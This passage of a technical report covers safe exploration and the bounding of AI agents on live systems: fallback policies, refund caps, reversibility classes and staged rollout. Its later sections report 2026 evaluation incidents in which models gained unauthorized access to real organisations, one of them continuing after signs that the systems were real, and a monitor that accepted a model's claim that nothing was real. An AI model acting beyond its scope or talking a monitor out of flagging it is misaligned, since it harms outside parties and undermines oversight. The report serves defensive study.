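**Widening a safe set.** These methods apply the idea behind SafeOpt to states and actions. Lu and colleagues start from one action known to be safe if repeated, such as running the fans and cooling water high. They then look for the largest ball of actions around it such that the program can take any sequence of actions from the ball without violating a limit, under every model that fits the data so far. In the example, the program can safely take any actions between 0 and 0.5, because y never exceeds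 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. As data accumulate, fewer models fit and the ball grows.

With a cautious fallback policy, an agent tries a new policy but switches to a trusted one while the trusted one can still keep the system safe. This requires both a trusted policy and an accurate estimate of the situations in which it still works. One version, recovery reinforcement learning, learns that estimate from stored data. According to *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, the method's success depends heavily on how many situations the data cover.

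| Method | What the designer needs beforehand | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimization | A starting policy within the limit, and many trial runs | An update overshoots the budget |
| Safety layer | The effect of each action on the next reading | The harm arrives later than the next reading |
| Shield | A model of all safety-relevant transitions | The model omits a danger |
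| Widening a safe set | One safe state or action, and an assumption about how far data generalize | The assumption is too generous, or so strict that the search stops |
| Fallback policy | A trusted policy, and an estimate of where it works | Control passes to it too late |

### Three hours of random changes in a Google data center

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google program that learned to cool a server floor by making random changes to the cooling equipment while the servers were running.

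Dozens of air handling units cool the floor, each with a fan and a water valve. Too little cooling can damage the servers. Previously, each unit had its own simple controller, tuned by hand. The new program started with a model that predicted no change in anything, and every 30 seconds it moved each fan speed and valve by a random amount:

new value = old value + v, with v drawn evenly from −Δ to Δ,

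and any result outside a safe range moved to the nearest edge of the range. The team took the ranges from historical data. They suggest that where no such data exist, the operator can start with a narrow range and widen it gradually. The cap Δ protected the hardware, which wears out faster under large changes. In this report's terms, the range limits the probe size and Δ limits how fast a probe may develop. The paper does not give numbers for either.

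After three hours, or 360 random adjustments to each control, the program had a linear model of how each unit affects nearby temperatures and air pressures. It then switched to *model-predictive control*. Every 30 seconds it planned the cheapest sequence of actions that would keep temperatures and pressures near their targets, carried out the first action, and planned again.

The team compared models trained on three kinds of data, running each for about a day. They counted the costs of fan power and water only when temperature and pressure were close to target.

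| Training data | Amount | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 3 hours | 110.2 |
| Records of the old controllers | 1 week | 117.9 |
| A controller that always acted on its current best estimate | 3 hours | 140.4 |

The model learned less from the week of records than from the random changes, even though the records contained 56 times as much data. The old controllers had kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the water, so the records mostly reflected that relationship and contained little information about the effects of the fans and valves. An operator who never departs from the baseline has the same problem, however much data the live system produces.

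The comparison has weaknesses. The first two models had almost the same cost (115.9 and 116.6) when times off target are included. The entering water was also warmer while the third model ran, and a reviewer questioned whether this was fair in one of the published reviews of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*. Lazic's team addressed this by comparing costs at similar water temperatures and server loads, and the model trained on random changes had the lowest cost in all four groups.

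The new program cut the dollar cost of cooling the server floor by 6% compared with the old controllers when it used the same kind of temperature target, and by about 9% when it controlled the temperature at the servers directly. It cost more than the old controllers when the water was cool and the load was light. The team compared one day of the new program with a week of the old system, and said that measuring the savings precisely would take longer experiments.

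There is less evidence for safety than for savings. The same reviewer asked whether the team had limited only the size of the changes or had also watched temperatures at critical points. The paper describes limits on the controls but does not report how often a temperature went too high during the three hours. The limits applied to each control separately, so they did not prevent every fan from running at its lowest speed at once. This was very unlikely, though, because each control moved at random, independently of dozens of others. Above all, turning up the fans and the water reliably cools a warm server room.

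### Results from 2026

Wendl and colleagues built a fallback method called SOOPER. The operator supplies a cautious policy, trained in a simulator or on stored data, that keeps total cost within a budget. At each step, the program pessimistically estimates the future cost of taking the new policy's action and then following the cautious policy from then on. If that estimate plus the cost so far is below the budget, it takes the new action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over.

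For example, suppose the budget is 10, a run has already cost 4, and later costs are not discounted. If the pessimistic estimate for the next action is 5, the total is 9 and the program takes the action. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11 and the cautious policy takes control. The rule serves much the same purpose as Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement, but it relies on a working fallback instead of a way back to the starting state.

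The pessimistic estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty about how the environment behaves. As the program gathers data, the penalty shrinks and the fallback steps in less often. Between real runs, the program trains inside its own learned model. A simulated run ends as soon as the fallback would take over, and the program then receives only the reward expected from the cautious policy. This encourages it to find behaviour that outperforms the fallback without triggering it.

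The proof guarantees, with a probability the operator chooses, that every policy used during learning keeps its average cost over runs within the budget, though a single run can exceed it. It also assumes known slope bounds and a known bound on a norm. Fiedler's team found for SafeOpt that nobody can work out a bound on this kind of norm in practice. The version Wendl's team ran estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks, so the experiments support the method more than the theorem.

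In five simulated tasks, the team trained the cautious policy under altered physics and then let SOOPER learn under the true physics. SOOPER stayed within the limit in all five, judged by average cost over batches of 128 runs. On each task, it performed at least about as well as any other method that stayed within the limit. The team also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. In five repetitions, it stayed within the limit throughout and ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy.

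*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* examines how far a safe set can grow. A larger set lets the program collect data from more places, which improves its model, and a better model makes it possible to certify a larger set. The method alternates between enlarging the set and improving the model until neither step makes further progress. For every state and action, it keeps a list of possible next states and uses a slope bound to remove those inconsistent with nearby observations. An action counts as safe only if the program can stay within the limits forever, whichever of the remaining next states occurs.

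In one test, the program controlled the acceleration of an object sliding along a line. The true slope bound is 1.73. The table shows how much of the largest possible safe set the method found when it assumed a higher bound.

| Assumed slope bound | Share of the largest safe set found |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 0.84% |

Overestimating the bound by 16% stopped the search almost immediately. When the assistant's operator tunes one setting, a bound that is too high only slows the search. Here the program must stay safe forever under every remaining possibility, so a little extra uncertainty can rule out almost everything. The test's whole-number grid probably made this worse, because the nearest untried state or action was always a full unit away.

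The method's results also depended heavily on its starting knowledge. Under the standard assumptions, the researchers gave it an exact model of a small region around the resting point, and it found about half of the largest safe set on a simulated pendulum. When they shrank that region to a single point, it found 0.04% of the set.

The researchers advise starting with a high slope bound and lowering it until the search makes progress, without going below the true value. They also suggest estimating the bound from stored data first, which is safer because an operator who doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop lowering the bound. In the reported tests on the sliding object, the assumed bound was never below the true one, so the absence of violations there is little evidence of what happens when an operator guesses too low.

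Both the Mars studies and this one assume that a robot goes where the program sends it, at least once the terrain is known, but real wheels skid. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) lets a robot enter a state only if the state is within the safety limit, the robot can reach the state without slipping into danger on the way, and it can return to the original safe set despite random slips.

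In one simulation, a robot had to cross a field of craters, but only 35% of its moves went in the intended direction and the rest went diagonally. In 80 trials, an earlier method that ignored randomness broke the safety limit 65% of the time. The new method reached its goal every time without breaking the limit.

The problem was harder when positions varied continuously. To make the calculation manageable, Shinde's team dropped the guarantee that the agent could return. In 425 runs of each method, the earlier method violated the limit in 49.8% of runs and the new one in 6.8%, but the new method reached the goal in only 70%. Letting it become less cautious whenever it ran out of permitted moves raised the share of runs that reached the goal to 88% and the share with violations to 9.9%.

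### From simulators to deployed systems

Simulations usually provide information that an operator would have to guess. Shinde's robot was given the rate at which it would slip. The sliding object's controller had a correct slope bound and an exact model of the region where the object began. These tests show that a method works when its assumptions hold, but on a live system the main doubt is whether they do. Even in a simulator, a modest mismatch can matter. Shinde's team attribute most of their remaining violations to imperfect parameters in the model of where danger lies.

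The few tests on real equipment are encouraging. Shinde's team had a robot arm push past crisp tins weighted with rocks and foam, in one easy and one hard arrangement. Both times it reached the far side without tipping a tin too far. The team compared it only with an arm that went straight through, so the demonstration doesn't show that the safety calculation was better than simply moving carefully. Wendl's race car test is stronger evidence, because the researchers didn't choose how the simulator differed from the real car.

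Google's experience suggests that the simplest parts of a method carry over best to real systems. Lu and colleagues developed their growing ball of safe actions with data center cooling in mind, and tested it on a simplified model of one cooling unit, checking only that the average state stayed within the limit. A year later, a team that included Lu and two of the same co-authors ran the experiment on a real server floor. They kept the idea of exploring only near behaviour already known to be safe, but used fixed ranges from past operation and small random steps, and gave no formal guarantee.

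Mistakes on all three real systems were also reversible. Somebody could put the car back on its track or stand up a fallen tin, and the fans could cool a warm room. None of these tests involved irreversible harm, which is a particular concern for language model agents that delete files or send messages. Before letting a program learn on a live system, the operator should identify the action that would restore safety from any state the program might reach, and test it from the worst of those states that is safe to create on purpose.

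## Testing agents that act on outside systems

An agent that sends messages, runs code or alters records can do irreparable damage. Keeping its policy close to a trusted one, for example by capping the likelihood ratio, limits how often it makes a mistake but not how much damage each mistake does. Suppose an assistant has a tool for refunding customers. Once in 10,000 refunds, the baseline version drops a decimal point and pays $5,000 instead of $50. A retrained version does this twice in 10,000. No reply has become more than twice as likely, and the KL divergence between the two policies is about 0.00004 nats. Each error still costs $4,950, and if the tool has no upper limit on refunds, an error with more zeros could cost millions.

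The possible harm can grow even if the model doesn't change, for example if the operator lets a refund tool reach business accounts as well as personal ones. Effects can also spread between systems. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how one web request can start background jobs, call other companies' services, write files and change a database.

The limit therefore has to apply to the actions. Software between the model and its tools checks every call against fixed rules, such as which accounts the agent may touch and how much it may spend. A second model is a poor substitute for these rules. Ang and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 whether database queries broke a simple policy, such as keeping an average quantity below 30. On 13 queries, the models' F1 score was only 0.4, where 1 means finding every violation with no false alarms. When the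 database enforced such policies, the results were the same every time and the queries ran almost as fast as before.

### The most a refund agent can lose

Suppose the software enforces three rules, again with invented numbers:

- No refund may exceed $100.
- All copies of the agent together may issue at most $5,000 in refunds per calendar day.
- The money leaves only after a fixed delay, during which a reviewer can cancel the refund.

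The reviewer checks pending refunds at 9 a.m. from Monday to Friday. A fault is worst if it begins just after Friday's check, because nobody will look again for 72 hours. When the reviewer cancels all pending refunds on Monday, the company loses only those whose delay has already ended.

| Delay before payment | Days whose refunds may already be paid | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Friday to Monday | $20,000 |
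| 24 hours | Friday to Sunday | $15,000 |
| 48 hours | Friday and Saturday | $10,000 |
| 96 hours | None | $0 |

The delay should be longer than the longest gap between reviews, including public holidays, plus the time the reviewer needs to act. The last row also assumes that the reviewer recognizes the fault at the first check.

Without the daily cap, an agent that issued one refund a second could lose $8.64 million under a 48-hour delay, because 24 hours' worth of refunds would have gone out. The cap resets at midnight, so an agent that has just spent Friday's $5,000 can start on Saturday's. Applying the cap to any 24-hour period would halve the worst loss in the third row. Removing the $100 limit would leave the totals in the table unchanged, but a single bad refund could then use up the daily cap. With the limit, using up the cap takes at least 50 refunds, which gives the reviewer more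 chances to notice.

Errors that build up slowly need a different check. If one of the agent's 50 refunds is wrong each day and the reviewer reads ten at random, finding an error takes five days on average. At $100 a day the loss is small, but only if the reviewer can tell a wrong refund from a right one.

The rules also have a price. Customers wait four days for their money, and a person has to handle every refund above $100.

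### Which actions can be undone

The delay leaves time to reverse a refund. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes sorting every action an agent can take into five classes by how well someone could reverse it.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Looking up an order | Act freely |
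| R1, restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, that leaves an acceptable result | Creating a database table that the agent can delete again | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to an account | Ask every time |
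| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Sending private data to an outsider | Never act without authorization |

An action counts as R1 only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. A pending refund can meet all three conditions if the software sends no confirmation until the delay ends. Once the money has left, recovering it requires the customer or the bank to cooperate, so the refund becomes R3.

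An action can therefore move to a worse class as time passes. If the agent publishes a wrong price and someone corrects it before any customer sees it, the correction fully undoes the error. If the correction comes two days later, customers may have placed orders and competitors may have copied the price. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover could plan its return by considering only the terrain, but whether an agent can undo an action on an outside system depends on what other people have done in the meantime.

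Restoring an old state can do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a second person's edit, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the second person's work in all eight tests. A method that combined the two versions removed only the agent's edit when the changes were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Undo commands can also restore less than they appear to. In Git, a system that records versions of software, the documented command for undoing an agent's save restored the files but lost the record that a merge was in progress.

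The classes are hard to assign. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools with help from an AI system. When Sufi reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, his ratings matched the first set for only 75 of 148 tools, and he moved 67 of the others to a more cautious class. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see an effect. An operator can settle such questions for one refund system more easily than anyone can for every tool.

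Two actions that look harmless separately can also do harm together, as when an agent reads a customer's records and then contacts an outside website. Waghmare and Sufi's software tracks what an agent has read and treats any later contact with an unapproved destination as R4. In replayed recordings of one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, their rule would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace to a particular action, compared with 18 for a rule that asks permission before every change. Their rule would have caught the other 11 because it treats reading a web page as a possible leak.

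Both rules triggered about 1.6 permission requests per harmless run. People who receive that many requests may start approving them without reading them, and a replay of recordings cannot measure this. Caps and delays still protect the operator if that happens.

### Working on a copy

*Branching* makes more actions reversible by giving the agent an isolated copy of the system. A person or program inspects what the agent changed, then applies the changes to the live system or discards the copy. The refund agent could work through a day's complaints on a copy of the order records, and the reviewer would see a list of proposed refunds before any took effect.

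The copy has to include everything the agent's work depends on. Ang and colleagues give the example of an agent whose Python program holds an open connection to a database. If the operator copies only the database, the program keeps outdated information in its memory, while copying only the program lets its experimental changes go into the real database. The safe fallback is to copy the computer's whole state, including memory, files and running programs. In preliminary tests, Ang's team saved one gigabyte of this state in 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for an existing tool.

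Current databases perform poorly when agents make many copies to try alternatives. Ang's team tested five, and none finished a benchmark in which agents branch repeatedly. In one 1,000-step trial, one system completed 3% because it limited the number of simultaneous copies, and another completed 17% in two hours. These results matter more for agents that search through hundreds of plans, because an operator who reviews one copy per task needs far fewer copies.

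Accepting the changes brings back the problem of later edits. If an employee refunds an order while the agent refunds it on its copy, accepting the agent's changes pays the customer twice. The software should check that the records the agent relied on are unchanged, and send the case back if they are not.

Outside services usually cannot be copied, and an email sent to a customer reaches a real person. The operator can hold outgoing messages until someone accepts the branch. If the agent needs a reply to continue, Ang and colleagues suggest that the service offer versions of its data, or that recorded or simulated responses replace it. As in offline replay, simulated responses are least reliable when the agent does something new. Branching also does not prevent leaks. An agent with a copy of the customer records and an open internet connection can still send them out, so the copy needs its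 own network limits.

### From a sandbox to the live system

The operator can give the refund agent more access in three stages.

1. In a *sandbox*, an isolated computer with invented customers, the agent has no connection to anything outside except the model that runs it. It moves on when it handles refunds correctly and the software blocks every call that the testers deliberately push past the limits.
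2. A *staging copy* duplicates the live system's software and realistic records, but payments go to a fake bank. This exposes faults that invented data hide, such as unusual currencies or orders that another program is changing. The agent moves on when its decisions match those of experienced staff, the team has rehearsed shutting it down, and each permitted action has a reversibility class.
3. On the *live system with restricted scope*, the agent first proposes refunds for staff to approve. It then issues them itself to 2% of customers, under tight caps. The operator widens one limit at a time, after checking the results under the previous one.

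A clean run in staging, like a rollout stage that shows no harm, gives little reassurance about rare errors. An agent that stayed within its scope in 600 test cases could still step outside it once every four days at 50 refunds a day, so good staging results alone don't justify loosening the caps.

Before each stage, the operator also has to check that the barrier around the agent works. If a staging copy accidentally holds the password to the real payment system, the agent can act on that system without the restrictions placed on live use. Several organisations discovered in 2026 that the barriers around their test environments were too weak.

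### Tests that went outside their scope in 2026

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a security incident in which models under evaluation had acted inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's later technical account, that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity by the agents on June 27. The alert came early enough to help, but on-call staff investigated it and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

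The disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to real organisations. The earliest was in April, and the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had not noticed the intrusions. The test instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it open. A later assessment by Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. Each of the runs involved lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, but Anthropic noticed the intrusions only when it searched the records afterwards.

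The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem on July 28. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents directed at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the agents did not break out of anything. The activity had begun three days before staff discovered it, and they contained it within about an hour of discovery. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, partly because a human reviewer refused a harmful contribution from one of the agents.

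These cases are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the exercises asked agents to attack something and the testers had switched off the safeguards that protect released models. They are stronger evidence about how to bound a test, since in each case a limit the testers relied on was missing or depended on the agent's judgement.

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models had written that they believed the systems were simulated. It later withdrew that claim. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, adding clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model mostly continued until the evidence was unambiguous. An agent's belief that it is in a test therefore does not protect the systems it can reach.

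AISI now requires a justification for giving an agent internet access. It is introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a test, and it says evaluators should limit in advance how far a capable agent could go beyond its task. It is also adding checks that each exercise has a solution within its scope, because some faulty instructions had led agents to conclude that none existed.

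Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar changes. A program now blocks a suspicious action before it takes place, ends the run and alerts a person. Outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards must commit to a set of practices, including:

- sealing the test environment from the internet by default, and verifying this before every evaluation
- having the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close human supervision, before the real tests start
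- stating which targets and actions are permitted, and phrasing limits as instructions, since a claim that there is no internet access may turn out to be false

Anthropic paused its outside cybersecurity tests until these practices were in place, and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most training had resumed by August 31, but some environments were still waiting for review. OpenAI organized its plan around containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

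Most of these measures also suit an ordinary business agent. The refund agent's operator can check the network barrier before each test, give the agent a way to report that it cannot finish a case, and let the monitor stop a run without waiting for a person's approval.

### How safety varies with the configuration

A test result applies to one configuration of a model, including its instructions, tools, safeguards and sampling method. Anthropic tested several models in simulations based partly on the incidents. In an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted this way only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so the rates on real systems could be quite different.

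Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three main incidents, and that the program that screens actions in Claude Code would have blocked two. A monitor that read the models' reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. This is a good reason for monitors to judge the actions themselves and give less weight to the agent's explanation.

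An agent's response to a harmful request can depend on when in a session the request arrives. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven openly available models 400 harmful requests, such as committing fraud or reading someone's private data. Before each request, the agent completed 0 to 20 ordinary tasks with the same tools. Another model judged whether the agent went along with the request. The table shows how often four of the models behaved safely.

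| Model | No earlier tasks | 1 task | 5 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.7% | 38.8% | 55.1% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.6% | 46.2% | 53.2% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 59.1% | 62.2% | 74.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 82.9% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 91.8% |

All seven models improved, by 9 to 52 percentage points. Some improvement remained even when the agent's own earlier replies were replaced with filler text, so Sun and colleagues conclude that the ordinary requests caused most of it. They hypothesize that these requests make the model behave more like a careful agent. They recommend having an agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before it receives a risky request.

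This advice helps only if every session starts that way, because the agent is otherwise least safe when a customer opens a new conversation. Even then, a large risk remains, since Llama 3.1 8B still went along with about 42% of the harmful requests after 20 tasks. The operator should test the refund agent both at the start of a session and later, and base its limits on the worse result.

Chance matters too. Deployed agents usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions on different days. Many safety tests run each request once, always taking the most likely next word. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, instead search through the sequences of actions an agent could take and calculate a safety score:

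score = total probability of the safe sequences ÷ total probability of all the sequences considered.

Suppose a request can lead to three sequences, with probabilities of 60%, 25% and 5%, and only the last deletes customer records. The two safe sequences make up 0.85 of the total probability of 0.90, so the score is 94%. A test that followed only the most likely sequence would pass the agent as safe. Repeating the request a few times would probably still miss rarer failures.

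Lin and colleagues report that their search found unsafe behaviour that single runs and small samples missed. But the score leaves out sequences below a chosen probability and depends on a model's judgement of which ones are unsafe. It is useful for comparing two versions of the refund agent, but a high score does not justify removing the caps. If the operator changes the model, adds a tool or adjusts how randomly the agent chooses its words, the new configuration should go back through staging and start again under the tightest limits.
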